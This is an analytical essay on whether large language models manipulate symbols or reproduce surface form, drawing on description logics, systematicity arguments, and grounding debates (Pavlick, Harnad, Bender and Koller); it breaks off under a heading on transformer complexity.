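# Do large language models manipulate symbolic knowledge or reproduce its surface form?

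## What counts as manipulating symbols

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Such models answer questions about logic, classes and rules, which researchers long thought only programs with explicit symbols could do. One common account is that the models manipulate symbolic knowledge: they keep track of which element stands where in a statement and apply rules that hold for any subject matter. The other is that they reproduce surface form, meaning the particular words and word patterns of a text rather than the logical structure those words express. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace much of the disagreement to unstated assumptions, including what each side means by "reasoning".

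### An ontology of invented classes

Take three statements about classes that do not exist:

- Every wug is a dax.
- Every dax is a fep.
- No fep is a blick.

It follows that no wug is a blick. Any given wug is a dax, because every wug is. It is therefore a fep, because every dax is, and so it is not a blick, because no fep is. This reasoning doesn't depend on which wug we consider, so the conclusion holds for all of them.

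You can follow this argument without knowing what a wug is. The same steps show that no sparrow is a mineral, given that every sparrow is a bird, every bird is an animal and no animal is a mineral. The steps are still valid with "teapot", "reptile", "planet" and "number", even though the first two premises become absurd. The steps use only the words "every" and "no", and the fact that "dax" ends one statement and begins the next.

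A set of formal statements about classes, their members and the relations between them is an ontology, and the statements are its axioms. In the usual notation the wug ontology reads:

Wug ⊑ Dax, Dax ⊑ Fep, Fep ⊑ ¬Blick

A ⊑ B means that A is a subclass of B, so every A is a B. This relation is also called "is-a" or subsumption. ¬Blick is the class of everything that is not a blick. Transitivity is the rule that if A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C. Applying it once gives Wug ⊑ Fep, and applying it again gives Wug ⊑ ¬Blick. The notation comes from description logics, a family of formal languages for ontologies. The more expressive ones can also define classes using relations and numbers.

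*A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012) explains the exact definition of "follows." Each class name stands for some subset of a collection of things, Δ. An ontology entails a statement when the statement is true for every choice of Δ and the subsets that makes all the axioms true. The wug axioms require Wug ⊆ Dax ⊆ Fep ⊆ Δ∖Blick, so they entail that no wug is a blick. They do not entail that every dax is a wug. In a world whose only object is a dax and a fep but neither a wug nor a blick, all three axioms are true and that statement is false.

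The *Primer* describes a name in a language of this kind as "just a syntactic identifier with no intrinsic meaning". *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference* (2023) contrasts this strict notion with textual entailment, a looser standard based on what people believe. In a test that uses the looser standard, a model can do well on sparrows by having absorbed common beliefs about them, but this doesn't help with an invented word such as "wug", because people have no beliefs about wugs.

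A symbol is a discrete element that rules can act on by its form and position, regardless of what it stands for. Much of the debate starts from a stricter definition that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad put together in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Under this definition, a symbol system consists of physical tokens that explicit rules combine and recombine based only on their shape. An observer must also be able to interpret the whole system, including its rules, consistently.

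### What a language model computes

When someone types the three wug statements into a chatbot and asks whether any wug is a blick, the program first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It usually splits an invented word into several tokens. It then assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers that is initially the same wherever that token occurs.

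The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts them in the light of the surrounding text. The operation that carries information from one place to another is attention. For the token at position i, an attention unit computes a weighted sum

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

over the tokens up to that point. Here vⱼ is a vector that the unit derives from token j, and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive, sum to 1 and grow with the relevance of token j to token i. So the "dax" of the second statement can take in information from the "dax" of the first, and with it something about the "wug" that came before. That makes subclass reasoning inside the network possible. It does not show that any such reasoning happens.

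After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. None of this code refers to classes or subclasses. If the network contains a rule for them, the rule is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training has set.

In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to make the token that actually came next in the text more probable, over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers. Since late 2024, they have also added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for solving problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, describes a simple form of this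 stage in which software checks the final answer and its format, and the model is given no human-written reasoning to copy. The developers' report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists the requirements as hard questions, a reliable way to verify answers and enough computing power. Habits such as checking earlier steps appeared without anyone demonstrating them.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that because a network predicts tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. This inference ignores the later stages of training and confuses the goal that shaped a system with what the system came to do. A network might predict the word after "so no wug is a" by using a table of word patterns or by applying transitivity, and the training goal is compatible with both.

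### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

A model can draw on knowledge stored in its weights during training (in-weights knowledge) or on information in the prompt (in-context knowledge). In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) write a network as a function f, with weights θ, that takes a question and a context as inputs. Training changes θ, whereas a prompt changes the model's behavior through the context and leaves θ fixed.

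The wug axioms are in-context knowledge. The fact that sparrows are birds is in-weights knowledge for any current model, so a model that answers correctly about sparrows may have derived the answer from the premises or retrieved a familiar fact without using them.

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, designed a test, PrOntoQA, to distinguish symbol manipulation from retrieval. Their software generates small ontologies of three to ten classes in three versions: true ones, false ones, and fictional ones with made-up class names. The fictional version leaves nothing to retrieve, and the false version is harsher because retrieval gives the wrong answer. *How to think step-by-step* (2024), which uses the same test, has an example in which vertebrates are carnivores and carnivores are spicy, so Rex the vertebrate must be spicy. The models tested in 2022, GPT-3 and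 its successor InstructGPT, made valid single steps even about fictional classes, but they went wrong less often when the ontology was true, so world knowledge was helping with a task that in principle didn't require it.

Rules can also apply to facts stored in a model's weights. A model might have to produce "A ⊑ C" after seeing "A ⊑ B" in one training document and "B ⊑ C" in another, with neither statement in the prompt. Success on prompts that use made-up words such as "wug" is weak evidence that it can do this.

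### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before it answers. In the wug example, the model might write that every wug is a dax and every dax is a fep, so every wug is a fep, and that no fep is a blick, so no wug is a blick. Writing out the steps helps because one pass through the network has a fixed number of layers and so a fixed number of operations in sequence. Once the model has written "every wug is a fep", those words are part of the input to the next pass, and only one step of the problem remains.

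Current models let the user choose how much reasoning the model writes out. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model averages 67.1% on eight reasoning benchmarks at an effort setting of 25, and 76.3% at 100, where it writes about two and a half times as many tokens. Any claim about whether language models manipulate symbols therefore has to specify whether the model wrote out its steps, and how many.

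Researchers can also grade the steps a model writes, which reveals problems that a plain accuracy score hides. Saparov and He translate each sentence of a chain of thought back into logic and check whether it follows from what came before. A step can be invalid, as when a model infers from "every cat is a carnivore" that every carnivore is a cat. It can also be valid but useless because it leads away from the conclusion to be proved.

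Researchers disagree about how far to trust the steps a model writes as a record of how it got its answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) treats the written trace as revealing whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or merely arrived at it. Millière and Buckner are more doubtful, and the experiments they cite support their doubt. The validity of a trace can be surprisingly unrelated to the correctness of the answer that follows, and some models did better after training on nonsense traces. A valid trace shows only that the model can produce valid steps, so testing whether the answer depended on them requires changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes too.

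### Three questions behind the word "truly"

People who ask whether a model truly manipulates symbols may be asking about its answers, its internal workings, or meaning. A system can meet the standard for one of these and not for another.

The question of form is whether the answers follow logical form whatever the content. Behavior is the right evidence here. A tester keeps the form fixed, varies the words, and looks for a content effect, a change in the logical judgment that comes from how believable or familiar the content is. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a public competition on syllogisms, gives the organizers' scoring formula:

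Score = Accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

where CE is the content effect. With no content effect the score equals the accuracy. A CE of 1 already divides it by about 1.7, so a system cannot win by being right mainly where the conclusion is plausible.

Behavioral tests can mislead in both directions. A model can pass without having the rule being tested, either because the test items were in its training data or because it relies on a statistical shortcut. For example, if most problems containing the word "no" have the answer "false", a model can score well by answering "false" whenever it sees "no". A model can also have the rule but fail because of something else in the task. People also show content effects, meaning that their accuracy depends on what a problem is about and not only on its logical form, but few conclude from this that people cannot reason.

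The question of mechanism is whether a model's internal states bind fillers to roles and whether rules then process them. A role is a position in a structure, and a filler is the element that occupies it. In "every wug is a dax", "wug" fills the subclass role and "dax" the superclass role, and swapping them makes a different claim. Keeping track of which filler occupies which role is called variable binding. Researchers have long disputed whether networks can do this without becoming symbol systems, and Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn sharpened the dispute in 1988.

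Correct answers don't settle whether a model manipulates symbols. Harnad gives the example of a thermostat, which behaves in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees" although the rule is not written anywhere inside it. Griffiths and colleagues argue similarly that, for both minds and networks, logic may correctly describe the problem a system solves while the process inside only approximates logic. The useful evidence comes from examining the network's internal states. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a feature off the internal vectors, can show that the information "dax is the class above wug" is present, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change the internal state so that it encodes a different superclass and check whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. Such experiments can also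 distinguish between the several ways vectors can encode roles and fillers.

A separate question is whether the symbols mean anything to the system itself. Grounding is the link between a symbol and the thing in the world it refers to. Harnad compared a system without grounding to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, going from one unexplained sign to the next. But by his own definition, symbol manipulation depends only on the symbols' shapes. An ordinary theorem-proving program follows logical form and has explicit rules inside, without attaching any meaning to its symbols. Showing that language models lack grounding would therefore not settle whether they follow logical form or what mechanism they use.

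Some researchers reject a definition that leaves out meaning. In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021) argue that something is a symbol only if someone treats it as one by convention. They also argue that symbol use is a matter of degree, and that a fluent user can invent new symbols and revise old ones for a purpose. On their view, the wug exercise tests only a small part of this ability. That seems right about meaning, since the word "wug" doesn't mean anything to anyone. Evidence about meaning has to come from how a model's training connects its words to the world, together with a theory of what sort of connection is enough.

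### What each hypothesis predicts

The symbolic hypothesis is that a model answers by applying general operations to roles and fillers, and that these operations work the same way for any words. The surface-form hypothesis is that a model answers from word patterns, so its success depends on how closely a problem resembles the training text. Serious defenders of the surface-form hypothesis claim that models can write new sentences by interpolating between familiar cases but become unreliable away from those cases. Four changes to the wug problem should distinguish between the two hypotheses.

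| Change | Symbolic hypothesis | Surface-form hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented words in place of familiar ones | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls, because no stored associations help |
| A longer chain, say twenty classes from Wug to Blick | Slow decline from occasional slips | Sharp drop beyond the lengths common in training |
| An irrelevant premise | Same answer, perhaps after more search | Answer shifts when the premise shares words with the question |
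| A reversed fact | Accepts valid reversals and rejects invalid ones | Accepts whichever wording is familiar |

Each of these tests has confounds. Invented words break into rare tokens, so a model may fail because it has trouble processing the words rather than the logic. Wug, dax, fep and blick are also stock nonsense words in psychology and linguistics, so a careful tester would make up new ones. Testing with false statements in familiar words is a good check on the result.

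Accuracy should decline somewhat on longer chains under either hypothesis. A system that applies the right rule with 99% reliability at each step completes twenty steps correctly about 82% of the time and a hundred about 37% of the time. The shape of the decline distinguishes the hypotheses, especially whether accuracy drops sharply near the length of the longest chains in the training data.

An irrelevant premise should not change a reasoner's conclusion. Krötzsch and colleagues note that description logics are monotonic, which means that adding axioms never removes a consequence. If every wug is a dax and no dax is a blick, then no wug is a blick, whatever else one learns about daxes. But an extra premise such as "every dax is a zorp" opens a second path, which can lead a reasoner astray. Saparov and He found that the models of 2022 made valid steps but chose badly between them. Such an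 error is a failure of planning and does not prove that the rule is missing. Adding only "every zorp is a mip" would be a much weaker test, because it shares no class with the problem.

Reversals are the most interesting case, because a statement's form alone determines whether its reversal holds. "No fep is a blick" implies "no blick is a fep", but "every wug is a dax" does not imply "every dax is a wug". Relations between individuals can also be reversed: if Julia is a parent of John, then John is a child of Julia. When this fact is in the prompt, the model can attend to both names. When it is stored in the weights, the surface-form hypothesis predicts that a model that learned the sentence about Julia may be unable to answer a question about John.

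There is also no sharp boundary between the two hypotheses. A word pattern such as "every _ is a _" is hard to distinguish from a rule if its blanks accept any word and its output can serve as input to the same pattern. Real models may fall anywhere between the two hypotheses, and in different places for different tasks. A model may be rule-like for facts in the prompt but not for facts in its weights, or reliable with a chain of thought and erratic without one. Millière and Buckner cite evidence of one such mixture, a circuit for syllogisms that works regardless of content until world knowledge from other parts of the network overrides it.

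## Philosophical arguments about structure and grounding

Decades before large language models existed, philosophers and psychologists were arguing about whether neural networks can process symbols. Their dispute was about the human mind, and many current arguments about language models started there.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In the 1980s a growing number of psychologists modeled the mind as a neural network, an approach that went by the name of connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), set it against what they called the classical view. On the classical view a thought has parts, as a sentence does, and thinking consists of operations that depend on how those parts fit together. In the networks of the time, as they read them, a thought was just an active node or group of nodes, and one thought led to another because training had strengthened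 the connection between them. Their argument goes like this:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The classical view explains this, because the two thoughts have the same parts in different positions.
3. A network either has representations with parts, and processes that respond to their arrangement, or it lacks them.
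4. If it lacks them, nothing in its design explains why the ability to think one of these thoughts comes with the ability to think the other.
5. If it has them, it implements a classical system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program.
6. So neural networks are no rival to the classical theory. They are either inadequate as a theory of thought or a description of its hardware.

To show that thought is systematic, Fodor and Pylyshyn start from language and compare learning English with memorizing an enormous phrase book. Someone who had only the phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker is in that position. Vocabulary is like a phrase book, however, since someone can know the word "cat" without ever having heard of a deciduous conifer. Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue from productivity,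 the capacity to understand endlessly many new sentences, but a connectionist could reply that nobody actually understands endlessly many. The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because it needs only pairs of short sentences.

Inference is systematic in the same way. People who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". A network with a separate node for each whole statement could lack the second ability, or could draw the inference only from premises it had acquired on a particular day, because nothing makes one node's connections depend on another's.

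The example closest to the wug ontology is about speed. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference works only if "slower than" stands for the same relation in both premises. It isn't enough for both relations to be transitive. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but you can't infer whether turtles are slower than Ferraris from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris."

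That is a difficulty for language models because their layers give the same word a different vector in each context. If the vector for "dax" in "every wug is a dax" has nothing stable in common with the vector for "dax" in "every dax is a fep", the model has no shared symbol with which to infer that every wug is a fep. Anyone who thinks that language models process symbols has to find something in those vectors that stays fixed across contexts.

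### Where the dilemma is open to attack

Some critics answered that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. Content effects, which Griffiths and colleagues note in both people and language models, support this answer. But people are still far more systematic than a phrase book, and that needs explaining.

I think a better answer is that training can supply what the design of a network leaves open.

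Fodor and Pylyshyn recognized that a connectionist could stipulate that every network able to represent aRb (a stands in relation R to b) can also represent bRa. They objected that a mechanism has to explain why this is so, and that the only known one was classical. Learning to predict text is now a candidate. English uses the same nouns as subjects and objects, so a network with limited capacity predicts better if it reuses one representation of "dogs" in both positions. This doesn't guarantee systematic generalization, however, and Griffiths and colleagues cite experiments in which networks failed to achieve it even when trained on perfectly systematic data. They attribute the better performance of recent models partly to scale and partly to training that gives a network practice at recombining familiar pieces.

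Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that this makes systematicity a lucky result of the data, whereas in people it looks like a law. That is a fair objection to networks as a theory of the human mind. It matters much less for deciding whether a particular language model handles symbols, because a model can be systematic even if nothing required it to be.

The other half of the dilemma is that a network with structured representations merely implements a classical system. *Systematicity redux* explains that to escape the dilemma, a connectionist has to account for systematicity without implementing a "language of thought", the sentence-like medium of the classical view. Paul Smolensky believed that vectors made this possible. His paper *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* described the tensor product representation, a way for vectors to carry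 structure. It combines a vector for each filler with a vector for its role and adds up the results.

Whether Smolensky's network merely implements a classical system depends on what "implement" means. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, says that one system implements another only if the higher-level description gives a complete and precise account of how the lower-level system behaves, as a Pascal program does for machine code. A classical system produces the parts of a representation whenever it produces the whole, just as writing "Jack loves Jill" requires writing "Jack". Smolensky's vector for the whole sentence need not contain the vector for Jack in this way, yet it can be used by a network to determine who loves whom. Guarini concludes that such a network is systematic without being classical.

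Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that one could just as easily wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini accepts this for neural networks in general but not for those that follow Smolensky's plan, which can form "Jill loves Jack" whenever they can form "Jack loves Jill". Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, described Smolensky's vectors as encoding classical trees and maintained that the solution still didn't work.

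Who won this exchange hardly matters for language models. If a model holds fillers in roles and processes them according to those roles, it manipulates symbols in the sense relevant to its mechanism. Whether to call that an implementation matters only for comparing theories of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks as implementations. Their standard is also looser than Harnad's, because they didn't require a system to contain written rules. They point out that a classical machine can have its whole program wired in, as long as the data it works on are explicit. By this standard, a language model must represent "every wug is a dax" with wug and dax as separable parts, but it doesn't need a stored statement of transitivity.

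### Pavlick on competence and performance

The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, asks whether language models could serve as scientific models of how adults understand language. She thinks test scores, the usual evidence in this debate, can't settle the question because they measure performance. The question is about competence, meaning the representations and processes that produce the performance. She argues that until researchers can describe these, they can neither assert nor deny that a language model works like a human mind. She grants that this is a higher standard than anyone sets for people, whose brains researchers can't inspect and alter so freely, but she thinks any candidate theory of the mind should have to meet it.

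She deliberately argued for what she considered the minority view among people who work on these questions, and concluded only that the debate was still "anybody's game".

Fodor and Pylyshyn had applied the same distinction between competence and performance to people. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", but they attributed this to limited resources such as memory. As evidence that speakers know more than their performance shows, they noted that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. Pavlick applies the same reasoning to networks, but a defender could then blame any failure on performance. Chain of thought offers a partial check because it gives a language model something like pencil and paper. If writing out the steps corrects an error, a shortage of working space is a plausible cause, though the written steps might instead supply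 an ability that the network lacks without them.

### Her answer on symbolic structure

Critics who say that networks lack symbolic structure rely on two facts that Pavlick accepts. Symbolic models explain a lot of human behavior very well, and in the studies she lists, published between 2017 and 2022, neural networks often failed at logical inference, at recombining known parts, and on problems unlike their training data. Her reply starts from the critics' own concession that networks can implement symbol systems. Fodor and Pylyshyn grant this, and so do Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum, who defended the language of thought in *The Best Game in Town* (2022). The remaining question is whether a network can learn to implement a symbol system when it is trained only to predict words and nobody has designed the structure into it.

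Pavlick considers it a distraction, for now, to ask whether the result would be real symbols or only an approximation of them. The distinction is worth arguing about only if the two lead to different predictions about people, and in that case experiments can decide between them.

Her most detailed evidence that networks learn reusable parts comes from a study of image classifiers that she ran with Charles Lovering. The networks were shown arrangements of shapes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each name depended on the kind of shape, the layout and the style of the stroke, but training rewarded only the correct name and provided no labels for these features. The networks learned to represent the features anyway. The same pattern of internal activity represented a circle whether the picture was a dax or a wix, and the researchers could remove the information about shape at a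 given layer without damaging the information about layout or stroke. This is the kind of stability across contexts that the turtle and Ferrari examples require.

For language models she relies mostly on other people's work. Researchers have found weights that respond to expressions of time in any format, and they have recovered parse trees and grammatical roles from the internal vectors. They have also altered the internals and seen the model's behavior change as a result. One such change makes a model treat a noun as a verb. Another changes the stored fact about Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and the model's predictions about his professional achievements shift to match. Without interventions like these, a critic could dismiss the symbol-like patterns as a by-product with no effect on the model's behavior.

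Pavlick also addresses the complaint that networks need far more examples than people do. A pretrained language model can learn many new tasks from a handful of examples, and her work suggests that it tends toward solutions with short descriptions, as symbolic learning programs do. She warns that it is often hard to tell whether a task was new to the model.

She acknowledges that the evidence is mainly about concepts and roles, and much less about the operations that work on them. In 2023 she had no evidence of the competence needed for logical inference or variable binding, which is most of what the wug problem requires.

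Another weakness of the image study is that its task never requires binding. Each picture has one kind of shape, one layout and one style of stroke, and a circle can never be a layout, so a bare list of features (circle, ring, fuzzy) identifies the picture completely. Such a list can't distinguish "every wug is a dax" from "every dax is a wug". Fodor and Pylyshyn had already warned against the obvious repair of adding features such as "John-as-agent". If that feature has no parts, it is no more closely related to "John-as-patient" than to "has a handle", and systematicity is again unexplained.

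Her only argument for variable binding is indirect. Language models write grammatical sentences whose structures never occurred in their training text, and she takes this as a strong sign that they have some binding mechanism. They may have one, but she is inferring a model's internal mechanism from its output, which she warns others not to do.

### The dictionary, the octopus and the vector

Even if a network processes structured symbols, a critic can object that they mean nothing to it, just as the entries in Harnad's Chinese–Chinese dictionary mean nothing to someone who knows no Chinese. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) take the issue to be intrinsic meaning, that is, whether a system's states are about anything apart from how people interpret them. They distinguish this from John Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which Searle doubted that any kind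 of AI could understand anything. Harnad asked how symbols come to be about things, and he criticized only symbolic programs, which he hoped to fix by combining them with neural networks.

Language models are neural networks whose vectors are less arbitrary than a programmer's labels. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "sparrow" should end up near "robin". But this connects words only to other words, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's problem returns as what they call the vector grounding problem. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, which connects people's words to things through their senses and actions. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025) raises a similar objection to vectors and adds that attempts to tie them to vision,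 action or dialogue often fall short of full grounding.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the objection its best-known form in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands talk over an undersea cable, and a very intelligent octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen the islands and starts out knowing no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict each speaker's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has no useful answer because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

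This story contains a prediction and a definition. The prediction is that a system trained on text will fail when someone needs help with an unfamiliar situation. This has held up poorly, since any current chatbot, trained on far more text than two islanders' small talk, will give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The definition is that meaning is a relation between words and communicative intent, the purpose for which a speaker uses them. If that is right, an octopus that gave excellent advice about bears still wouldn't mean anything by it, so building better models does not rebut this part of the argument.

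### Pavlick's answer on grounding

Pavlick replies that critics run together two different demands, one for communicative intent and one for contact with the world.

She answers the demand for intent by pointing out that people use symbols to calculate as well as to communicate. Someone might invent a private notation to work out a problem and mean something definite by each sign without planning to show it to anyone. According to conceptual role semantics, this use of symbols is the basic one, and a symbol gets its meaning mainly from its role in thought and inference. Whether a language model means anything would then depend on the computations between its input and its output.

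The same theory can be used to answer the objection that understanding requires contact with the world. We understand the phrase "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" from its definition, without having met anyone it refers to. Pavlick also cites a study of children's ideas about raccoons, in which no change to an animal's observable properties seemed to alter their beliefs about what makes it a raccoon.

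In her other reply, she accepts that words must connect to things but argues that they can do so through other people. Hardly any reader has met her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, but readers can now refer to her because they got the name from someone who has met her. People learn most of what they know about the world this way. On this view, a language model that reads what people have written would connect its words to things through those people.

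The two replies have different weak points. Conceptual role semantics bases meaning on inference, where Pavlick's evidence about structure was weakest. On this theory, a model that can't draw the right conclusions from "every wug is a dax" would lack the meaning of that sentence. The reply about chains avoids this problem, but passing on a name seems to take more than repeating it. A reader of Pavlick's article intends to use "Jean Pavlick" for whoever Pavlick was using it for, while a parrot that picked up the sound would have no such intention.

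Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argued in 2025 that a language model's outputs are meaningless, because they could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, and it cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind. They reject both of Pavlick's ways of avoiding this conclusion, deference to human speakers and conceptual roles. They allow that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from reading the outputs. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a premise, either by giving an account of meaning without intentions or by arguing that some states of a language model function as intentions. Neither is easy to establish without first agreeing on a theory of meaning.

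### Mapping words onto colors

Pavlick's experimental evidence on grounding concerns structure. If the relations among color words inside a text-only model mirror the relations among the colors themselves, linking a few of the words to their colors should be enough to align the rest. She compares this to being lost in the woods, where a person who learns which way is north and which is east can work out south and west.

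Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried this with colors and spatial directions. For colors, the prompt contained sixty examples that paired an RGB code (three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue) with a name, such as [255, 165, 0] with "orange". In one version, the examples covered only the primary and secondary colors and 54 shades of pink and red, and the model had to name distant colors such as navy. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that the right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, against 13% by chance. The scoring was strict, so "wine" counted as wrong when the listed answer was "dark red".

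Many web pages list RGB codes next to color names, so the model might have memorized the pairs. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the color space, which gives each color a new code but preserves the relations among colors. The largest models still did better with the rotated codes than with codes assigned at random.

An earlier study, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021), compared human color perception with the vectors for color words in three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. It placed 330 standard color chips, each named by 51 people, in a space where distance corresponds to how different two colors look. This space and the models' vector spaces were similar, with exceptions for words such as "orange" and "violet" that have other senses. Pavlick counts the exceptions in favor of conceptual role semantics,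 since the fruit is part of the role that "orange" plays.

She also describes work in which researchers fed images to a text-only language model through a simple linear projection. The model could write captions even when the image network had learned from pictures alone. When it made mistakes, it confused related objects, such as calling a tennis racket a baseball bat.

The color experiment is limited evidence of grounding because an RGB code is itself a string of digits, so the experiment maps text to text. The comparison with human perception is better evidence. A more basic problem is that matching structure doesn't determine what words refer to. Sparrow ⊑ Bird ⊑ Animal has the same structure as Square ⊑ Rectangle ⊑ Polygon, so something else has to determine which of the two a model's symbols are about. In the color experiment, the sixty labeled examples determined what the symbols referred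 to. Patel and Pavlick reasonably conclude only that text-only models may learn enough structure to be grounded with little data. Harnad could accept that and still say that nobody had grounded them yet.

Pavlick is also cautious about tests of what text-only models know about the physical world. When a model does worse than people, nobody knows whether its lack of grounding is the cause, because there is no grounded model with the same language training to compare it with. She and her colleagues tried to make that comparison with cooking videos and found no difference between the two models. The result suited her argument, but she declined to use it because they might have trained the grounded model badly.

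Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of "grounding" (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic) and argue that only referential grounding, the link between a representation and what it is about, matters for the vector grounding problem. In the final version of their article (2025), they set two conditions for it. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. In their view, fine-tuning on human feedback can produce states that meet both conditions, because people reward answers partly for describing the world accurately, and this selects the internal states that lead to those answers. On this account, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

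Training on feedback is the most promising route to grounding for a system that learns from text, but much depends on what the feedback selects for. If raters reward answers that merely sound right, they select for states that track what raters believe. Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker has a different problem, because a reward for valid proofs about invented classes selects for good reasoning but not for states that track real things such as sparrows.

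### Following rules without reference

That last case shows that a system can follow rules without its symbols being grounded, and the definition of entailment explains why. An entailed statement holds under every interpretation that makes the axioms true, so valid reasoning can't depend on which interpretation is the real one. Every valid step would remain valid if all the names stood for different things.

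A system can also be grounded without having inferential structure. An image classifier that has learned to label photographs of sparrows is causally linked to sparrows and has been selected for tracking them, but it may be unable to infer anything from the fact that something is a sparrow.

The octopus in Bender and Koller's story could solve the wug problem if it had learned from the cable how "every" and "no" work, and nothing in the story rules that out. It couldn't check whether the axioms are true of anything on the islands. Logical words may be an exception to the demand for grounding, because "every" doesn't refer to any object in the world. If any words get their meaning from their role in inference, logical words do, and a system that used "every" correctly in all inferences would have a good claim to know what it means.

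### Symbols as a description of the problem

Two years after her article, Pavlick joined Griffiths and three others in proposing a way to settle the older dispute. Their proposal relies on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of analysis. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level describes the representations and processes the system uses to solve it, and the implementation level describes how these exist physically. Marr's example was bird flight, where aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, and feathers, muscles and bones explain how.

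On this proposal, symbols belong to the computational level, and neural networks give an increasingly good account of the algorithmic level. In the wug problem, logic would define the right answer, but the process that finds it might only approximate logic.

Griffiths and colleagues mainly argue that neural networks now produce behavior that once seemed to require symbols. A language model can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in its training data. Even for GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 67% of generated sentences had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Such behavior is therefore no longer proof that people think in symbols or, by the same reasoning, that language models do. Griffiths and colleagues leave open the possibility that networks succeed by implementing symbolic systems.

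They concede that misspellings, capital letters or a change of tone can alter how a model responds to a dangerous request, which is closer to reproducing stored phrases than to applying rules. They also concede that language models learn from trillions of words, while a child needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and that the networks that behave most symbolically all learned from the products of symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics.

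The psychologist Gary Marcus, who defends symbolic accounts of the mind, argued in 2022 that GPT-3 drew on an immense store of sentences by people who knew what they were talking about, but itself had "no idea how the world works". This no longer describes what models can do, but his point that they borrow structure from human writers still stands. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum argue more carefully that networks might match biological minds, but only by implementing representations with discrete parts, predicates and arguments, and fillers that are independent of their roles. Some of their evidence comes from infants and animals, which have had no training in language or code. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly predicted that an animal able to learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn the reverse. If they are right, symbolic structure in living minds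 can't come from culture alone. Griffiths and colleagues also concede that networks trained on child-sized amounts of data do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

This is a serious gap in the case for networks as a theory of the human mind, but it doesn't count against the claim that a trained language model manipulates symbols. How a model acquired its structure doesn't affect whether it has that structure. A network trained on a million textbooks has learned transitivity if it handles made-up categories like wugs and daxes the same way it handles sparrows and birds.

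## What transformers can compute in principle

Most language models are transformers, the design described earlier in which attention connects a stack of layers. This design limits what a model can compute, whatever its weights. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory they need, can therefore rule out some accounts of how a model reasons before anyone tests the model.

### Subclass reasoning is path-finding

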